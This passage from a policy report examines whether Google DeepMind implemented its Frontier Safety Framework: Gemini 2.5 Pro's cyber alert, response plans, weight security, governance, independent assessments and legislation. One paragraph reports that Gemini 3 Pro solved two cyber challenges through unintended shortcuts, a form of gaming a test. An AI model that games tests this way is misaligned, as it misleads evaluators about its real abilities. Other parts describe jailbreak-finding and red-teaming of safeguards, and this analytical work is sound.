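Other evidence suggests that the tests were unfinished. The spokesperson who described the pre-release testing to Nolan and Kahn did not mention the framework. Google also relied on its Gemini 2.0 results, which it would have had little need for if it already had a full set of results for 2.5 Pro.

On 17 April, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston, the governance adviser who criticized the first card, had offered two explanations for the missing results. One was that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model", and perhaps still hadn't. The other was that it had a new policy of withholding results until a model was available to all users. The second explanation now looks wrong, because Google published the results while 2.5 Pro was still a preview.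 That doesn't prove the testing was unfinished, since writing up sensitive results and deciding which details are safe to publish also take time.

Google had framework results for 2.5 Pro by 9 May at the latest. It once stated that the testing came before release, but later changed that sentence. Nothing published establishes that the framework tests were complete on 25 March. Version 2.0 of the framework required only "regular" testing, so Google could have released the model before running these tests without breaking its own rules.

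The judgment of Google's response depends partly on when it got the results. If Google had them before the release, it launched the model knowing about the alert and still had no finished plan more than six weeks later. If they arrived in April, the plan was only a few weeks old on 9 May, but people had been using the model before Google knew it had crossed the threshold.

### A plan still in preparation

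In the May card, Google named more frequent model testing as one measure. It also wrote that it had "accelerated our mitigation efforts" and was "putting in place our response plan".

The framework's wording supports the view that the procedure was working as designed. Under version 2.0, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind first assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with outside experts if needed. This assessment then informs "the formulation and application of a response plan". Google could not have finished the plan on the day of the alert, because the framework has it write the plan afterwards. The safety buffer is meant to give it time for this.

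Google also acted quickly on one of the two measures. It reran part of the cyber testing on the 6 May version, which solved 22 challenges (5 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard). The March version had solved 21, and a difference of one means very little. Google concluded that the new version had not reached the CCL either. It didn't say whether it finished the retest before releasing the new version or only by the time it updated the card three days later.

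More should arguably have been ready. Google had warned that revisions over the next few months might reach the CCL, and it released a revision six weeks after the first version, while it was still preparing the plan. Testing more often helps the company learn sooner that it needs protections, but doesn't protect anyone by itself.

The cards also show no new protection against cyberattacks. The April card, which had no results, and the May card, which reported the alert, list the same six general mitigations, such as filtering the training data, training the model on human feedback and filtering requests or answers in the product. In May, Google also listed the kinds of harmful content it tries to stop its models from producing. That list includes hate speech and bad medical advice but doesn't mention cyberattacks, although they might fall under "dangerous content". Google may have made changes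 that it did not describe, and it would have had good reason not to give attackers the details.

The two views are best reconciled by separating decisions that depend on the test results from those that do not. Google could not have known before testing which stages of an attack 2.5 Pro would be good at, so it had to choose the exact filters afterwards. But it could have settled beforehand who would write the plan, how long they had, and which kinds of monitoring they would try first. In version 1.0, Google had counted preparing mitigation plans "in advance" as part of the approach it was following. It did not mention any such preparations, though the word "accelerating" suggests that some work on mitigations was under way but unfinished.

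On this evidence, the warning system worked and the protections were not ready. The framework did not yet require them to be, because the model was below the CCL. But Google had promised a "fully implemented" framework in its May 2024 blog post, and protections it was still hurrying to build do not meet the strictest reading of that phrase.

### The protections that followed

Google's later documents let readers follow the same cyber threshold for almost a year. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of the model that works on several ideas in parallel before answering, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the next generation. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, gives a short summary for the model after that in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google judged that all of these models had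 reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

| Model | Date of card or report | Hard challenges solved | Protections against cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | By 9 May 2025 | 4 of 12 | Work "accelerated", response plan in preparation |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 4 of 12 | "Deployed mitigations", not described |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 | Filters, training to refuse harmful requests, red teams |
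| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not given in the summary | Still active |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because Google changed some challenges and gave the newer models different tools and numbers of attempts.

By August, Google had moved from preparing protections to using them, at most 129 days after it released 2.5 Pro. That is longer than the three months that version 1.0 had allowed between rounds of testing. If 2.5 Pro's successors had improved as fast as Google feared, one of them could have reached the CCL before the protections were in place. In Google's judgment, none did, so the protections arrived in time, though nobody could have known in the spring that they would.

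In November, Google DeepMind finally described what the cyber protections do. The model is supposed to refuse requests when its answer would give concrete help with an attack. It may still explain known vulnerabilities, discuss how to write secure code, and answer general questions about attack methods if the information is easy to find online and the user has no specific target. This is a sensible line, since security staff need to ask many of the same questions as attackers. Red teams inside and outside the company look for ways around the safeguards. Google DeepMind judged that the safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but published no figures on how often they fail.

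Gemini 3 Pro also came close to the test's maximum score. Google DeepMind counted 11 of the 12 hard challenges as solved. It included 2 in which the model had found an unintended shortcut, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. To show that the model was still below the CCL, the company relied on preliminary results from 13 new challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish, none of which the model completed.

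Google DeepMind said it built the harder test because it expected the old one to become inadequate. A test of complete attacks is also closer to what the CCL is about, and the company kept the alert in force on the basis of the old challenges. The timing could still look suspicious, because the new test came just as a model mastered the old one, but the change to the CCL itself is a more serious problem. The version 2.0 definition mentioned a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the CCL if it gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the definition gives no number. The May and November verdicts therefore rest on different definitions, and an outsider can't work out whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the CCL under the old one.

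### A second alert, with protections in place

Deep Think set off another alarm, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google asked 15 experts, 8 of them internal, to try to get help with specific attack scenarios and to estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it gave substantial help in some parts of the process, compared with searching the web. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself. (It concluded later that the model had not.)

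This time, Google had protections ready at launch. It trained the model and built surrounding systems to block dangerous answers, and it limited how many requests each user could make. Software flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including weapons specialists, and Google could disable the accounts of people who misused the model. Google also wrote a safety case, as version 2.0 required for a model at the CCL, and an internal council reviewed the case before launch. Outside testing groups had reported only interim results by then.

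The weapons alert is the strongest evidence that Google's response procedure could work from start to finish. It also shows why the company needed to prepare early. In the spring, 2.5 Pro had not reached the alert threshold for these weapons. About four months later, Google could not rule out that a successor had reached the CCL, so it did not have long to write a plan between a first warning and a possible emergency. The protections must have been in development before Deep Think's testing ended. That fits Shah and Farquhar's later claim that the framework led Google to start on mitigations well before it needed them, but the finished work dates from the summer of 2025.

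By autumn 2026, Google was also restricting who could use a model. On 30 September, it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) that selected cybersecurity defenders got it first, through the Fairwind Program. Their version lacked the usual safeguards so that they could find and fix weaknesses.

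Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on how well the cyber safeguards cover dangerous requests and how well they resist attempts to get around them. It also describes monitoring after launch and the trusted-access scheme. The Gemini 2.5 Pro cards have nothing comparable. Holding Argon back is a clear public example of Google delaying a general release for safety reasons, but it came 18 months after the 2.5 Pro alert and is little evidence of who could have stopped a launch in early 2025.

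### How secure were the weights?

Neither the April card nor the May card for 2.5 Pro mentions how Google protected the model's weights from theft. For the CCL that 2.5 Pro was approaching, version 2.0 of the framework recommended security at about RAND's second level. The model was still below the CCL, so weaker security in March would not have broken the framework's rules, but Google might have had only a few months to improve it.

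The Deep Think card seems to be the first document in which Google named the security level it had reached. Google wrote there that its security mitigations "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", RAND's second security level. "Already" implies that they were aligned before 1 August, but Google gave no date. It probably had that level of security by March. A company of Google's size is unlikely to have gone from well below the second level to meeting it in four months, and Rohin Shah had mentioned in 2024 that Google was already taking some of the measures in RAND's third level.

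Even so, "aligned with" is vaguer than "meets", and Google did not report any outside check. The next report was less specific because it did not name a security level. In it, Google DeepMind wrote that Google was committed to "the highest standards of security" for Gemini 3 Pro and listed measures such as access controls, physical security and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. Readers could not tell from this whether or how security had changed since August.

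In none of these documents does Google claim to have reached the third or fourth security level, which version 2.0 recommended for models that could speed up or automate AI research. No model had set off an alert for those abilities, so Google did not need such security yet. Google presumably had not finished building it in early 2025, since it wrote that February that such work would take time. It has since raised the security standard for misuse to "Security Level 2+", according to the analysis of the April 2026 revision in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

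### Who reviewed the response?

Google said in both 2.5 Pro cards, as it had in the card for 2.0 Flash, that its Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions. It did not say that the council had seen the results of the framework tests. The council may well have known about the cyber alert before it approved the release, particularly if the tests were finished by then, but the cards do not establish this.

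The AGI Safety Council, which version 2.0 had named as a body that might approve response plans, does not appear in either card. Google did not name anyone who had approved the cyber response plan or give a deadline for having it ready.

Google was more specific in the Deep Think card, writing that the Responsibility and Safety Council "reviewed" the safety case for weapons risks before launch. This is direct evidence that a named body handled a document the framework required, but Google did not mention whether the council had asked for changes. Three months later, Google DeepMind attributed the approval of Gemini 3 Pro only to "Google's internal decision making processes". In April 2026, Google added a section on governance to the framework, but the analysis of version 3.1 calls that section "thin" and finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment.

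## Can outsiders tell whether the target was met?

Outsiders can only partly tell whether the target was met. Published documents show which dangerous-capability tests Google has described and when it first matched security levels to Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), but outsiders can't find out when Google ran most of its tests, where it set its alert thresholds, or who could have stopped a release. Even an auditor with full access couldn't answer a few questions, because Google never set a standard to check against.

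The table divides up each item on the checklist inferred from version 1.0.

| Checklist item | Visible in published documents | Visible only with access to Google's records | Impossible to settle, for lack of a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for seven CCLs | Which tests Google has described | Unpublished tests; the alert thresholds | How good a test had to be |
| Testing schedule | Release dates and a few hints about timing | The dates of the tests; growth in effective compute | Whether three months "of fine-tuning progress" means three calendar months |
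| Safety buffer | The rule itself | The forecast behind each threshold | How confident in the forecast Google had to be |
| Response plans | That Google was preparing one in May 2025 | The plan, its date and its author | How soon a plan was due |
| Protections | The broad measures Google reports | How well they work | Which level each CCL called for under version 1.0 |
| Power to stop | That a council "made release decisions" | Any release the council refused | Which body had to hold the power |

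Anyone who reads the two versions of the framework can see that version 1.0 didn't match security levels to CCLs and version 2.0 did. Outsiders can't tell exactly when the framework tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro took place, because public documents are consistent with any date up to 9 May 2025. An employee with the test logs could presumably find the date quickly. But nobody could tell from the logs when the "piloting" of version 1.0 had become implementation, even if they recorded three rounds of tests, all on time.

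A published result also proves that a test existed by the date of publication, but the lack of one proves little. Days after Google released 2.5 Pro, the newsletter Transformer complained that without a model card "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". That was fair at the time, but Google turned out to have a full set of framework results for the model by early May, and it may have had some of them at the release. Google has said nothing about a test for expert help with bioweapons, and it may or may not have run one.

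### What independent assessors judged

Several groups have graded or compared Google DeepMind's safety work since early 2025. They mostly read documents, because those are what they can get, and none seems to have examined the 2025 target.

The most extensive assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In July 2025, a few months after the target date, its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C−, or 1.76 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The company came third of seven, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Its grade rose to a C in the December edition. Announcing that edition, Cumming (2025) complained that companies across the industry were falling short of their public commitments. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Google DeepMind another C, with a score of 2.01, and ranked it third of nine.

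For the 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Google DeepMind and four other companies answered the institute's survey.

Two of the six domains relate to implementation. Under "safety frameworks", where Google DeepMind got a C, the reviewers judge the published text. Under "risk assessment", where it got a C+, they are supposed to look at "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". This is the closest any of these graders comes to checking whether Google implemented its framework, but it covers each company's current flagship models, so the C+ describes Google's testing in 2026. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company met its own deadlines.

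The C doesn't show that Google had half-implemented its framework. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. It doesn't try to grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough.

Two of the institute's comments on Google DeepMind are more useful here than the grades. It says it is unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, which was the last item on the checklist. It also asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". That wording implies that version 1.0 firmly promised a pause, which it never did, but the later text is certainly weaker.

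SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in AI risk management, rates only the published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the "safety frameworks" grade, but had its own reviewers do the scoring. If the two ratings agree, they therefore don't count as two separate confirmations.

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies notes which of nine common elements each one contains, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but doesn't score them. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has all nine, as do five of the other policies. But METR was recording what companies had written, and for accountability it counted "intentions" to set up oversight, so a policy could have all nine elements even if the company had not run any tests.

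The same comparison roughly tracks adherence to the Seoul commitments. METR counted twenty companies that had signed, including four that joined after the summit, and twelve that had published a policy. The Future of Life Institute also has an indicator for adherence to the commitments. It is part of the "information sharing" domain, in which Google DeepMind got a B−. Publication is the easy part of the commitments to track, and Google had published its policy before it signed.

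Stein-Perlman probably came closest to assessing practice, because he compared companies' test reports with the conclusions the companies drew from them. But according to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated his two tracking websites in September 2025.

### The lawmakers' letter

The most prominent complaint about Google's conduct in this period came from British politicians. On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis in which members of several parties accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". TIME reported the story first, and Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Both reported 60 signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

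The signatories based their case on the Seoul commitments, in particular the paragraph on transparency. They wrote that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, published a "minimal" model card a month later, and refused to tell journalists whether government bodies had tested the model. They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, because a model that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

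The point about government testing is the strongest. At Seoul, companies agreed to disclose "how, if at all" outside actors such as governments were involved in testing. The words "if at all" mean that Google could have kept the promise by saying that no government was involved. It gave no answer, and confidentiality is a weak excuse because a yes or no reveals nothing about the model.

The complaint about the model card is weaker. By the time of the letter, Google had added the framework results to the card and described outside testing in its June report, but the letter mentions neither. Someone who read only the letter would think Google had published much less than it had.

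Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, only after the release on 25 March. Any testing by the institute therefore came too late to inform the decision to release the model. Google's reply answered a question journalists had been asking since the spring, but whether Google breached its commitment is less clear, because the letter concedes that Google had promised input from independent evaluators only "as appropriate".

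In July, a member of parliament asked the British government what assessment it had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied, in *Google*, that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the AI Security Institute was in "ongoing discussions" with developers, including Google DeepMind, about implementing their frameworks. The reply gave no assessment of Google's compliance, but the discussions suggest that officials may know a good deal about implementation that they haven't made public.

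Neither the letter nor the reply is about the 2025 target, which concerned practice inside the company and not openness.

The signatories made three demands, and Google has since moved towards meeting the first, to define "deployment" in a way that matches ordinary usage. Version 3.1 defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside the company, with a separate category for small private trials. The experimental release of 2.5 Pro would clearly count as an external deployment. There is no evidence that the letter caused the change. Google had already extended its main safety review to all external deployments in version 3.0, published 24 days after the letter, and had probably started drafting that text before the letter appeared.

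The other two demands were a timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers, with the dates of their work. Google DeepMind described outside testers' findings in the section of its Gemini 3 Pro report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)".

### A target that outsiders could check

Anthropic has published such a target. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In one goal, dated 19 February 2026, Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, in the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set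 a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it would judge success by a report comparing the two sets of findings.

The archive then announced that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bug bounties it had run between April and September. It has a date for the goal, a date for its completion, and a test that connects them, while Google's target had nothing comparable.

The uncertainty of the research didn't prevent any of this. Anthropic wrote that it had only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal and that progress might be hard to predict.

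The comparison is a little unfair to Google because its target covered a whole framework, while Anthropic's goal was one narrow piece of engineering, written almost two years later. Anthropic also judged its own result, so outsiders have to trust its assessment. And because Anthropic met the goal, the case is a weak test of whether it would report a miss.

Still, Google could have done something similar in a few lines. It could have said that by 31 March 2025 each of the seven CCLs would have a test and a written alert threshold, and that staff would have run every test at least twice on its best model, no more than three months apart. After that date, it could have published the test dates and named any CCL that still lacked a test. Outsiders could then have checked whether Google met the target under the second reading of "implemented" and, for the most part, under the first.

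Confidentiality is a weak objection to a report like that, since it contains no threshold values or test questions. Test dates might reveal a release schedule, but that stops mattering once the model is out. Naming a missing test might help an attacker find what Google doesn't test for. Google evidently thought this risk was tolerable in May 2025, when it wrote in the 2.5 Pro model card that it had no dedicated test for models that speed up AI research.

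A company that reports on itself can leave out what embarrasses it, so outsiders may not learn about those things unless someone else investigates.

### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that companies pay an independent party to check whether they follow their own frameworks. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework itself is good enough. A compliance reviewer could find that Google had done everything in version 1.0 without judging whether a sixfold buffer was wide enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Google DeepMind for an independent audit.

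Outside testers already examine Google's models. For Gemini 3 Pro, they judged the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse to be "moderate" on a four-step scale. Such tests don't show whether Google wrote down its alert thresholds before it saw the results, or who approved a response plan. Google DeepMind wrote that the outside findings "confirmed the effectiveness" of its risk assessment process, but that is the company's own interpretation.

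Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition. The last column of the table applies them to the 2025 target.

| Approach | What the reviewer sees | What the public learns | What it could have settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Published documents, organization charts | That a review took place | Almost nothing |
| More ambitious | Also internal reports and interviews with staff | The overall result | Which CCLs had tests, when Google ran them, who approved response plans |
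| Comprehensive | Also evidence of daily practice, and technical systems such as code | A summary report | Also whether effective compute and security matched Google's account |

The minimalist version of the review would have been nearly useless here, since the reviewer would have read much the same documents as everyone else. The middle version would have answered most of the open questions without requiring access to a model's weights.

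Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing two kinds of reviewer. They think the four biggest accounting firms know how to do compliance work and keep secrets but know little about advanced AI, while specialist testers such as METR have the opposite strengths. They also consider security auditors, but one of the firms they name, Mandiant, belongs to Google, which would rule it out as a reviewer of Google DeepMind.

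Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who learns about security systems and unreleased products could leak that information or fail to store it safely. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and showing them sensitive papers only in a supervised room. The risk seems small for a check on test dates and alert thresholds.

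An outside review requires reviewers' fees, which grow with the length of the job, and time from senior managers and lawyers. Some of this money and time is needed whatever the company's size, so the burden is lighter for Google than for its smaller rivals. Google's size creates a different problem, because a reviewer may be reluctant to give a bad report to a client it wants to keep. Homewood and colleagues respond that auditors also have a reputation to protect, which is true, but accounting scandals have still occurred. Employees may also withhold information for fear of retaliation or of creating evidence for a lawsuit.

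The objection that applies most strongly to version 1.0 is that reviewers can't check vague commitments. Homewood and colleagues cite Google's statement in version 2.0 that it expects its security measures "to evolve substantially" as an example of wording that needs work. They recommend turning a framework into a list of controls and checking each one. The checklist used here is a crude attempt at that, and its last column shows where a reviewer would get stuck. A reviewer could still report that a commitment was too vague to assess, and in early 2025 that finding would have been useful because Google could have fixed the wording in the next version.

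Timing would also have been a problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every twelve months. A first review on the anniversary of version 1.0 would have fallen in May 2025, more than three months after Google replaced that version, so the reviewer would first have had to ask which version to use.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which Google belongs, holds that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes "but do not replace" them. In this case, the internal processes are the only checks, and nobody outside can see them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further than Homewood and colleagues and call for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". These audits would cover a company's security practices, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

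### Would current rules catch a similar case?

METR quotes a clause of California's Senate Bill 53 that requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer that published a framework and left it unimplemented for nine months, as Google's target allowed, would arguably be in breach of it from the start.

The clause requires a developer to implement its framework and to publish it, but outsiders can check only the publication for themselves. The clause itself does not require a developer to prove implementation to the public, so a breach would probably come to light only if officials investigated or an employee spoke up. What a developer must implement also depends on the framework's wording. A company that has written that it "aims" to do something, or "may" do it, can comply without doing much, so the law gives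 companies a reason to avoid firm commitments.

This matters for Google because its framework seems to also serve as its compliance document. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet their legal obligations and that Google DeepMind apparently has not. The reviewer welcomes the apparent use of a single framework, but any hedge Google adds to it may also weaken a legal obligation.

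New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 may add to these duties. The Future of Life Institute lists both, along with California's law, as in force or due to take effect.

Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under one of its measures, also quoted by METR, signatories define levels of risk that are "measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This would have helped with version 1.0 of the framework. It is harder to say whether the present version meets this measure, because the cyber CCL no longer includes a number. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still want Google to make its thresholds measurable.

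A measurable threshold makes implementation easier to check, but it doesn't establish who will check it. Homewood and colleagues report that the third draft of the code recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. Such an assessment is useful to the company, but the public learns from it only if the company publishes it.

Google's own rules have improved in some respects. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was the latest listed on Google DeepMind's framework page in late July 2026. In it, Google commits to assessing a new frontier model against the CCLs before its first external deployment, except for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. Releasing a model like 2.5 Pro to the public before running these tests would now break the framework, though it would not have done so in March 2025.

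Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a company tested a model before releasing it. If the company publishes the results on the day of release, it must have run the tests first, even if it doesn't give the dates. If the results come weeks later, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers have to take the company's word that it tested the model before release.

The yearly review of Google's adherence to the framework is less helpful. Version 3.1 lists a "record of adherence" among the information the review will draw on. That record, if Google keeps one, is exactly what an outsider would want to see, but the review still goes to internal governance bodies, with no promise of publication. Google also "aims" to share information with governments, but only if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A missed round of tests, or a missed deadline for the whole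 framework, would not meet that condition.

Version 3.1 has a short section on governance, in which Google writes that it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks, but doesn't name them. The GovAI reviewer points out that readers of the public text still can't tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The same questions were open in version 1.0, two years earlier.

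Google's reports on individual models have changed the most since the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card, which had a single line about the framework. The Google report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long and has sections on how staff tried to draw out the model's full abilities and on independent testing. If Google had published a similar report for Gemini 2.0 in February 2025, outsiders could have settled much of the argument about which CCLs had tests.

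Even good reports don't show whether Google has moved an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the weapons alert threshold in August 2025. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it "under the updated FSF", which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Google doesn't publish the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model was less useful to an attacker or the threshold had moved. Version 3.1 explicitly allows such changes. If Google judges that a model which sets off an alert is still far from the CCL and that the risks are acceptable, its response plan may consist of updating the alert threshold. That could be quite reasonable, since a badly placed threshold isn't useful, but outsiders would see only that the alert was no longer being set off.
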